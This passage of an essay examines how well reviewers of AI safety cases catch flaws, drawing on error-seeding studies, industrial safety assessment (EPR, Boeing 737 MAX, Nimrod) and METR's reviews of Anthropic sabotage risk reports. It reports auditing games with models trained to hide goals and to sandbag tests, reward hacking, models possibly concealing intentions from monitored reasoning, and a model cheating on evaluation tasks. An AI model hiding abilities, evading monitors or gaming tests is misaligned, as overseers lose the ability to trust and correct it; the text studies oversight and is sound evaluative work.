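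Referees do not seem to catch natural flaws any more often than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they noticed only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. This is a little below the rates for planted errors, although the flaws were of a different kind.

To measure how well reviewers find natural flaws, researchers first need someone to examine each document more thoroughly. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, two specialists judged whether each of 119 manuscripts on medical trials adequately reported nine points. The researchers then gave each manuscript to a junior researcher who had never reviewed a trial but had a checklist tool and some online training. The junior researchers' judgments matched the specialists' on an average of 6.39 points,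 compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process and 4.5 expected from tossing a coin. A checklist could also help with the routine parts of a safety case, though it covers only what its writers thought to include.

### Airport screeners and rare targets

Like reviewers of catastrophic risk, airport screeners get little feedback from their work, because they almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners then see threats more often and learn how well they are doing, and the airport can measure their performance.

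The rarity matters because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times the share of targets when targets appeared in 1 percent of images rather than 50 percent. Trained radiologists and security officers show the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when no more than one image in ten contains one.

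Some of these misses occur because searchers become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that this reluctance lowers both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate. Searchers also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

The effect is hard to remove. Researchers in one study tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

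Serious flaws are probably much more common in safety cases than bombs are in luggage, and reading an argument differs from searching an image. But a reviewer who has approved a company's last ten releases may also come to expect to find nothing. A test in which every document contains a serious flaw would then overstate how well she does in her normal work.

### Finding a behavior that someone has hidden

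Most AI safety cases rely on tests of the model, and the people who run those tests can miss things. Researchers measure how well testers find problems with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and another team, which doesn't know what the first team did, tries to find it.

In a 2025 game at Anthropic, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scored the model's behavior. With only four teams, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. The game had no honest models, so it could not measure how often the teams would have accused one.

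People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each model, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the model not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

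Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which had another AI model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Tools for examining or changing the model's internal activity helped with some models but did less well overall, and one of them lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the audited models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group and 22.2 percent with the hardest.

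Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and still failed. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries describing this, but mistook the behavior for a tendency to flatter. A company should therefore not assume that reviewers who are given more access will use it well.

These rates don't measure false alarms, since every model had a planted flaw. An agent that always guessed the same ten common bad habits would also succeed some of the time without any evidence.

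*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the game with the research organization FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that hid their abilities and three honest ones. The red team could also give the models odd but harmless habits that might look suspicious.

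The auditors, another three or four people, first had 160 person-hours in which they could read the models' answers, try different prompts, and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was hiding its abilities.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
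|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, but a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they accused all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two with hidden behaviors. If we count only those two models, the detection rate was 50 percent, about as good as the better tools in *AuditBench*. But the false-alarm rate was 100 percent, so an accusation from this team was no evidence against a model.

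The auditors might have done better with more time. Training a model on one correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of both dishonest models, but the auditors ran out of time to try this on every model and test. They would still have had some false alarms, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. For now, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train models this way before testing them, since removing hidden underperformance is easier than detecting it. They also say that ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

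### AI systems that look for errors in papers

AI companies are likely to use AI to help review their safety cases, so it matters how well AI systems find errors in documents. Most of the evidence comes from scientific papers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran perhaps the most thorough test. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning, and gave the altered papers to 12 AI reviewers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included calculation mistakes and citations that misrepresented their source. The reviewers also received a clean copy of each paper.

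On the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 70.6 percent of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3 percent. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1 percent and Skepthical 76.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Two small models built for reviewing papers found less than 3 percent in either field. Detailed instructions helped some models a lot. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent of the astrophysics errors with a one-sentence request for a referee report and 37.3 percent with the detailed instructions.

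Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent on the clean copies. This is encouraging, but AI models and software were used to classify complaints as wrong. Complaints about mathematics were checked with Skepthical's own mathematics module, so the check may share some of that system's mistakes.

Skepthical's biggest advantage was in checking astrophysics citations, where it found 46.7 percent of the planted errors and no other system found more than 26.7 percent. It was the only system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers. A reviewer of a safety case similarly needs access to the company's sources, including its internal test reports.

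Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so different systems often caught different errors. But if the 11 systems in the results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, far below the 7 in 100 that they all missed.

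All seven flaws were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged that it was missing. Leaving a hazard out of a safety case is the same kind of flaw, and may be the most dangerous kind.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and only a small part of them were about the planted errors. Some of the others may identify flaws that were already in the papers, but someone would have to check about 50 comments per paper to find out.

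AI systems have done worse in tests limited to errors that undermine a paper's findings. *FLAWS* (2025) collected 713 pairs, each consisting of a paper and a planted error that invalidates one of its key claims. GPT-5, the best model tested, found 39.1 percent of the errors even though it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) found 27 percent of the errors in 115 papers whose findings, results or conclusions no longer held up. These systems were older or smaller than the best ones in the other two studies, so the kind of error may explain only part of the difference. In some of the *ProReviewer* failures, the system wrote down the error in its notes but left it out of the final review. A human reviewer can also leave out an error they noticed, and a manager who reads only the report would not see the omission.

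### How far to trust a measured rate

The oldest criticism of error seeding is that artificial flaws may not resemble natural ones. AI models caught so many of the errors in Litvak's first set that there was little room to measure improvement, and he needed several attempts to make the set harder. Whoever plants the flaws can therefore raise or lower the detection rate by choosing easier or harder ones, so a 70 percent detection rate means little unless the reader knows which flaws were planted.

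Comparisons between reviewers are more trustworthy. If two reviewers look for the same realistic planted flaws and one finds twice as many, she is probably better at finding natural flaws too. As with Cooke's calibration questions for experts, a low score is also more informative than a high one, at least when the flaws are simple.

Reviewers may also learn how the planter works. An altered number will often conflict with other numbers in the document, and a reviewer can notice this without understanding the argument. Planted behaviors in models may be recognizable too. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have them changes a small, recognizable part of it, and that behavior that emerges on its own may be harder to find. The UK game reduced this problem by giving honest models odd habits, so that signs of extra training were not evidence of a planted behavior. Planters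 can similarly make harmless changes to the sound copies of a document. They also need new flaws for each test. Litvak published all his material even though it could then no longer serve as a test, because others can repeat the exercise with new papers.

The rate at which reviewers catch planted flaws does not measure how well they find unknown hazards, because nobody can plant a hazard that nobody has thought of. The closest substitute is to delete a known hazard from a safety case and see whether the reviewer notices the gap. If she misses it, there is little reason to expect her to think of a new hazard. Noticing it doesn't show that she could, since she may have remembered the hazard from another safety case.

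### A test for reviewers of safety cases

A workable test could use fragments of safety cases, each short enough to review in half a day. Half of the fragments would contain one serious planted flaw. The Google DeepMind review suggests several realistic flaws. A fragment might treat tests of a language model on its own as if they covered the model with its tools and memory, cite a source that does not support the claim, or leave out a route to harm. Specialists who did not plant the flaws should confirm that each one would matter to the decision, and check the supposedly sound fragments for unplanted flaws.

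Medical educators already use papers with planted flaws. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes five such papers, each with ten deliberate errors. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts.

The reviewers should have the same time, tools and access as in their real work. They can be told the company tests them, but not how many fragments have flaws. A flaw should count as found only if the final report identifies it and explains why it matters, because a vague complaint about insufficient testing would fit almost any safety case. Judges should examine every objection to a supposedly sound fragment before calling it a false alarm, in case the reviewer has found a natural flaw that the specialists missed.

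Suppose ten reviewers each review four flawed fragments and four sound ones. This would take 40 working days, or about two person-months, half the time the Google DeepMind review took. If they find 24 of the 40 flaws and object to eight of the 40 sound fragments, their detection rate is 60 percent (95 percent interval about 43 to 75 percent) and their false-alarm rate is 20 percent (9 to 36 percent). If 30 percent of safety cases have a serious flaw, a clean review by an average member of this group would lower the chance of a serious flaw from 30 percent to about 18 percent. The chance would be 11 percent if both rates were at the favorable ends of their intervals. If both were at the unfavorable ends, it would be 28 percent, only slightly below the 30 percent expected without a review.

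A test of this size could therefore identify a very bad review process but could not show that a decent one was good. It would provide even less information about each reviewer, who would have seen only four flaws. Companies could get narrower intervals by sharing fragments and combining their results. AI reviewers are much easier to test in large numbers, since Litvak paid only about 30 cents per paper for the best system.

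The company could also plant a few flaws in a copy of a real safety case, which would be more realistic. Someone outside the review would have to keep a list of the flaws and make sure the people deciding on the release saw only the original. Afterwards the reviewers should learn what they missed, although the medical trials suggest this feedback would improve their performance only slightly.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested reviewers of AI safety cases this way. Auditing games test people and AI agents who examine a model directly, and the studies of scientific papers use a different kind of document. Google DeepMind's safety case and the critique of it are public, so researchers could start by checking which of the 20 doubts are justified and then counting how many of the justified doubts new reviewers find. They would have to exclude anyone who had already read the critique.

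## Independent safety assessors in rail, nuclear power and aviation

Engineers in rail, nuclear power and aviation have relied on independent reviewers for decades, often for systems whose failures are too rare to count. Regulators in these industries set rules for who may act as a reviewer, what they must examine, and what happens when the reviewer and the developer disagree. They have mostly not tried to measure how many flaws a reviewer finds.

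### Independence on a railway project

A company that supplies railway signals must show that a fault will not turn a signal green while a train is on the track ahead. European engineers follow EN 50126 for railway systems in general and EN 50129 for signaling electronics, and assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. At SIL 4, a function should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. By the 3/n rule, a supplier would need about 300 million hours without a failure to show this from experience. The supplier instead writes a safety case, which an independent safety assessor reviews.

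The standard separates the assessor from the designer, who builds the system; the verifier, who checks the output of each stage of the work; and the validator, who judges whether the finished system meets its safety requirements. The table shows the main rules in NEN's *EN 50129* (2018), the Dutch edition of the standard.

| | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| May the designer verify or validate the same system? | No | No |
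| May one person both verify and validate? | Yes | Yes |
| May the validator report to the project manager? | Yes | No |
| May the assessor report to the project manager? | No | No |
| May the assessor work for the supplier or the operator? | Yes | Yes |

Only the validator's reporting line changes with the level. Even for the most critical functions, the assessor may be employed by the company that built the system, as long as she is outside the project team.

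*When is the Assessor independent?* (2008), a practitioner's blog post about an earlier edition, recommended outside assessors for complex projects and for SIL 3 and 4. It also explained that safety authorities often accepted in-house assessors because these assessors know the product well, their company's reputation depends on their integrity, and suppliers pay outside assessors too. The last point is a good one, because an outside firm that hopes for the next contract also has a reason to please the supplier.

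A new edition came out in May 2026, and countries have until May 2029 to withdraw the old one. BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), the British version, lists the main changes, which cover matters such as cybersecurity and software tools but not the assessor's independence.

The authorities, rather than the assessor, grant safety approval. But according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), they will not consider an application until an assessor has examined both the system and its safety case.

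### The European assessment body

European Union law requires a second kind of reviewer, called an assessment body, for any significant technical, operational or organizational change to the railway. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Guidance on the independent assessment of CCS ICs* (2022) explains that for the European Train Control System, the common European signaling system, an accredited assessment body must do the work that the standards assign to the independent safety assessor.

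The company proposing the change (the proposer) chooses and pays the assessment body. Jovicic (2022), in *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, writes that the body must be free of financial pressure and independent of the design, risk assessment, operation and maintenance of the system under review, though it may be part of the proposer's organization. Some areas of railway engineering have so few experts that there may be nobody qualified outside the company, and the rules then allow competence to take priority over full independence.

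The assessors decide independently of the proposer which risks are most serious and follow a sample of them from beginning to end, which Jovicic calls a vertical slice. For example, if one hazard is that a train receives the wrong speed limit, the assessors would check how the proposer identified it, who is responsible for controlling it, what safety measure that person chose, and whether engineers installed it. A reviewer who read only the hazard list or only the test results could miss a gap between them. The assessors are not allowed to suggest a specific solution, because they would later have to judge their own idea.

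If the assessors find a problem, they log it and track it until the proposer has resolved it. Any remaining disagreement goes into their final report. The report is not binding, so the proposer can go ahead anyway, but must justify its decision in writing and sign a declaration that it has controlled all the identified risks.

The report matters most when a national safety authority decides whether to authorize a new train or signaling system. The authority has to take account of the proposer's declaration, which is based on the report, and may not demand further checks unless it can show a substantial safety risk. This spares companies from repeating the same analysis in every country. But if the assessors miss a flaw, an official in another country who suspects it needs strong evidence before she can demand checks that might find it.

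If an authority discovers a problem with an assessment body's work, it can complain to the organization that accredited the body, which can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. This gives even an in-house assessor a reason to be careful, although the penalty depends on someone noticing the bad work.

The proposer decides whether a change is significant enough to need an assessment body, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. The assessors are not allowed to question that decision, though the national authority can examine it later. An AI company could use the same discretion to describe a new model as a minor update and avoid a review.

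### Nuclear power and the EPR

At British nuclear operators, employees or contractors who did not write the safety case assess it. The standard conditions of a site license also require the operator to take important proposals to a nuclear safety committee. If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell the regulator and give reasons, so a disputed finding reaches someone the operator does not employ.

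The regulator is the second layer. It charges the industry for its work, but the industry cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. The regulator can also refuse permission to build or run a reactor. For new designs, Britain introduced an assessment that companies can go through before construction starts. Officials look first at the safety claims, then at the arguments for them, and then at the detailed evidence.

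The EPR, a large pressurized water reactor from the French company Areva, was one of the first designs to go through this process. In 2009, companies were building EPRs in Finland and France, but none was running yet. The regulators objected mainly to the computers that control the reactor.

A reactor has one set of systems to run it and another to shut it down safely if something goes wrong. The second set has to work even when the first has caused the problem, so engineers try to keep the two separate. Suppose a protection system fails to respond once in 10,000 times, and its backup fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million times. But if the two are connected, so that 10 percent of the faults that disable the protection system also disable the backup, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one in 90,000. The connection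 makes it about 11 times more likely that both fail, even though each system's own failure rate is unchanged.

The Finnish regulator, STUK, raised questions about the EPR's systems in 2008. In April 2009 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, made the matter a formal Regulatory Issue in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). World Nuclear News' *Long hard road to new build* reported that HSE thought the design was too complex and might depend too heavily on interconnected computers. If the problem remained, HSE could exclude the control systems from its acceptance of the design.

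On November 2, 2009, the British and Finnish nuclear regulators and their French counterpart, ASN, published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They had found broadly similar problems in slightly different versions of the design. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009) quoted them as finding "a high degree of complex interconnectivity between the control and safety systems". Three regulators with the same objection are more convincing than one, but these three were not fully independent of each other. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, they reached their common view through meetings of an international working group.

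Areva replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety. This was true in the sense that the regulators had not predicted an accident, but they had objected that the companies could not yet show that the design was safe. In a letter translated by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, ASN doubted that the companies could ever show this with the existing design and asked the French utility EDF to start looking at alternatives.

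For the British version of the design, the companies added a backup safety system that does not use computers. They also restricted communication so that the protection system could send information to less important systems but not receive it from them. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reported that HSE was satisfied and had closed the issue in 2010. Some work was unfinished, and HSE downgraded it to a less serious category, according to Energia.gr's *UK nuclear body closes regulatory issue on EPR reactor*.

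In this case, reviewers examined a design before it had any operating record, found a weakness in its structure, and got it changed. This counts as effective challenge, even though the changes cost time and money and nobody can know whether the original design would have caused an accident in 60 years of operation. The changes were harder to make in Finland and France, where construction was well advanced, than in Britain, where it had not begun.

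The dispute also shows how a regulator can pursue a serious objection without stopping all other work. When HSE assessed the arguments for the EPR, it found no reason related to the control systems to stop the design from moving to the next stage. HSE could let the work continue because it could still withhold final acceptance.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers. Boeing chose and paid the employees who checked, with FAA authority, whether parts of a design met the regulations. The FAA decided which questions to delegate and which to keep for its own engineers, and only the FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft.

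The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their different position changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle like the older versions. MCAS could push the nose down without pilot input, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about 12 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after about six minutes. In both cases a false sensor reading had activated MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people.

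The FAA then asked experts from NASA and aviation authorities in several countries to examine how it had certified the aircraft. They published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its employees who held FAA authority.

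*FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) also reports the finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. An FAA engineer might therefore have read several of them without learning how MCAS, the sensor and the pilot would affect one another. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case made a similar complaint about its tests.

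Boeing's safety analysis depended on the assumption that if MCAS activated by mistake, the crew would recognize and correct the problem within about four seconds. A false activation would then be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, so Boeing could justify using a single sensor. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure revealed that Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, but the company did not tell the FAA.

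One slow response does not show how most pilots would react, but it should have prompted more tests. Anyone with a simulator could have tested the assumption before the crashes by giving ordinary airline pilots the failure together with the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. A lack of outcome data therefore did not cause the crashes. The people who knew the assumption was doubtful did not tell the people who could have refused certification.

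The House committee found that Boeing also extended MCAS to low-speed flight during development and increased how far it could move the tail each time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA officials who had approved the earlier version did not know how powerful it had become. A reviewer of an AI model has the same problem if the company keeps training the model after the review.

The House committee described two cases in which FAA technical experts objected to a Boeing design and their managers sided with Boeing. One was about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, and the other was about protecting the 787 from lightning.

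Even after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA did not act quickly enough. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Despite the crash and this estimate, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to get the FAA's approval for each employee who exercises the agency's authority, and allowed fines for supervisors who interfere with those employees. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the work of a separate team of safety, systems and flight-test experts that the agency set up for the redesign of MCAS.

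### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

The loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, is the closest of these cases to a failed review of an AI safety case, because the aircraft had a safety case that an independent adviser had endorsed. On September 2, 2006, it caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

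BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case in the years before the accident. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

BAE Systems was supposed to identify each hazard, assess it and say what should be done about it. Haddon-Cave found that it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified". One of these was the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, fire around the hot pipe. The safety case listed it, but nobody had finished assessing it. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and did not disclose how much remained.

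QinetiQ's staff could have discovered this by counting the open hazards, but they had not read BAE Systems' reports, and the person they sent to a crucial meeting was poorly briefed. QinetiQ still endorsed the work. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Ministry's own team gave the task to a relatively junior person, did not read the reports carefully, and signed off the work. The team had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ had never clarified its own role.

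Haddon-Cave thought many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a way to document a conclusion they had already reached. According to a summary by the consultancy Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he also complained that audits tend to examine the process of producing a safety case rather than its contents. An auditor could have confirmed that BAE Systems delivered its reports, that an adviser attended the meetings and that the right people signed, without finding the open hazards.

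The Ministry of Defence later created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate and oversee military flying independently. DE&S, the Ministry's procurement organization, calls this one of the most significant results of the inquiry.

### Why the EPR review worked and the others failed

The reviewed organizations paid for much of the review in every case, so payment alone does not explain the difference. Payment mattered most where the payer could also choose the reviewer or affect the reviewer's career. Boeing's authorized employees worked for a company that wanted its aircraft certified, and QinetiQ's customer was the project team that needed the safety case finished. The EPR companies, however, could not choose a different regulator, and the regulators' careers did not depend on how soon a reactor opened.

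The nuclear regulators had specialists who understood control systems well enough to explain what was wrong with the design. The FAA had too few specialists, and those it had lacked important information. With its background, QinetiQ could surely have found people able to read a hazard list, but it did not put enough effort into the work.

The difference in influence is more surprising because the FAA had as much legal power as the nuclear regulators. It could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not use that power over MCAS because nobody told it that the assumption about pilots was a serious problem. QinetiQ could have withheld its endorsement, but we don't know whether the Ministry would have listened. Reviewers therefore need both the authority to block a project and access to unfavorable evidence, including test results the developer would prefer to leave out.

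These cases cannot show how often independent assessment works. Investigators study accidents closely, so failures become well known, while a routine objection that leads to a repair rarely gets publicity. The EPR dispute became public partly because three regulators issued an unusual joint statement. Assessors may do much better on average than the two disasters suggest, or they may miss many flaws that never cause an accident.

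### What carries over to AI

The three industries have several kinds of evidence that reviewers of AI lack. Railway engineers know the physics of many of their components. In a traditional signaling relay, for example, gravity opens the contacts when the power fails, and the signal turns red. The new version of EN 50129, a railway signaling standard, includes nearly 20 pages listing how hardware components can fail. A reviewer can go through the list and ask what happens in each case, but nobody has a comparable list for the internal parts of a language model.

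Engineers also have accident records. CENELEC's *EN 50126-2* (2017) includes an annex on using failure and accident statistics to set a tolerable rate for a hazard. Aviation has millions of flights a year and detailed crash investigations, so an assessor can tell whether an assumption about engines or weather is reasonable. Such records can mislead people, as they did with the Nimrod, but having them is better than having none.

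European railway law gives companies three ways to justify a risk. They can follow an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already accepted as safe, or estimate the risk directly. The first two require much less argument than the third. AI companies have few codes of practice tested by experience. They can compare a new model with its predecessor, but the new model's greater abilities are often the reason for the review. That leaves direct estimation, the hardest of the three for an AI catastrophe.

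However, these advantages are smaller than they seem. Railway engineers distinguish between random faults, such as a worn-out component, and systematic faults, such as a mistake in the design or software. They can use component data to predict how often random faults will occur. For systematic faults, they rely on careful methods, separate roles and independent review, much as an AI company would have to. The worst flaws in these cases were systematic. The EPR's problem was in how its systems were connected, MCAS depended on an assumption about pilots, and the Nimrod's hazards went unassessed.

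The precedent is good for flaws like these, and AI companies could copy several of the procedures. A reviewer could follow a few hazards from beginning to end, as railway assessors do. A company that rejects a finding could be required to explain why to someone outside the company, as British nuclear operators are. It could also be required to hand over any test result that contradicts an important assumption, which might have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

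Approval of an AI system by an independent reviewer would justify much less confidence than approval in these industries, even if the reviewer followed exactly the same procedure. A railway assessor who accepts a SIL 4 function relies on component data and decades of experience with similar equipment, as well as her review of the safety argument. The reviewer of an AI system would have only the argument and some tests.

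Her objections could still be as strong as those to the EPR. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, for example, she can object that both may have the same fault, even if no accident has occurred. But the nuclear regulators could cite a principle their industry already accepted, that safety systems must be independent of control systems. An AI reviewer will often have to persuade the company to accept the principle first.

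## Independence, access and influence of outside reviewers at AI companies

Outside reviewers at AI companies usually have to ask for documents that a nuclear regulator could demand. The company decides what they see and how much of it they may publish. Bank supervisors' conditions for effective challenge, which are incentives, competence and influence, apply to these reviewers too, but they need access first, because even an honest expert can't object to evidence they haven't seen.

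Much of the published record comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies the risk that people will lose control of them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a risk report on sabotage by AI models. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as leaving a hidden weakness in the company's code for a future model to exploit. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR spent about ten weeks on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed that the risk was low.

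Anthropic gave METR the full report, including passages it planned to withhold from the public, along with a draft critique by an internal team. METR wrote a checklist of assumptions that its conclusion would depend on, such as that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one.

The checklist led to the most useful finding of the review. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to omit the intention but still act on it. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its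 report.

METR relied on Anthropic to investigate honestly. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. To test the checklist answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about reasoning that Opus 4 never writes down. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognizing a test, or keeping quiet about a bad goal, might be simple enough to do without written reasoning. METR still thought the model's abilities were too limited for this to create much risk.

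An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. METR therefore influenced the text, but the count doesn't show how many flaws METR missed. Comparing METR's list with the internal team's would not help much, because METR had read the internal critique, so the two reviews were not independent.

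METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February and March 2026. It asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points and again agreed with the overall conclusion. But in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was uncertain about one of the company's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected models could recognize many of these tests as artificial. It had also found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

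METR also criticized Anthropic's evidence that the model could not do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that better tools could bring the model to that level within three months. At first, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, but it knew too little about the process to judge how much.

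METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, so part of its assurance came from outcome data. A few weeks of heavy use can rule out frequent, noticeable problems, but the report was about rare ones.

Anthropic revised this report too, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, which lets readers see how Anthropic responded to the criticism. METR recommends the first review, which covers the report as METR received it.

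Most of the changes that METR describes were to the reports. Both models were already in use when METR finished, so its reviews could not affect the decision to release them. METR also recommended practical changes, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, but it is unclear whether Anthropic did this. Anthropic suggested steps to reduce training pressure on the written reasoning of future models. This is the closest thing to a change in practice, but it falls short of the changed models that bank supervisors wanted as evidence of influence.

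### An objection that later data supported

In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical of a different Anthropic report, the company's February risk report. METR thought the section on whether AI could automate Anthropic's own research did not adequately support its conclusion. It again objected to a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and METR's own research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took Anthropic's expected revisions into account, still contained this objection.

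METR was able to check this between August 12 and October 29, when Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff, and it published the results on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mostly as assistants, so AI had apparently sped up the work without automating it, as METR had warned it might.

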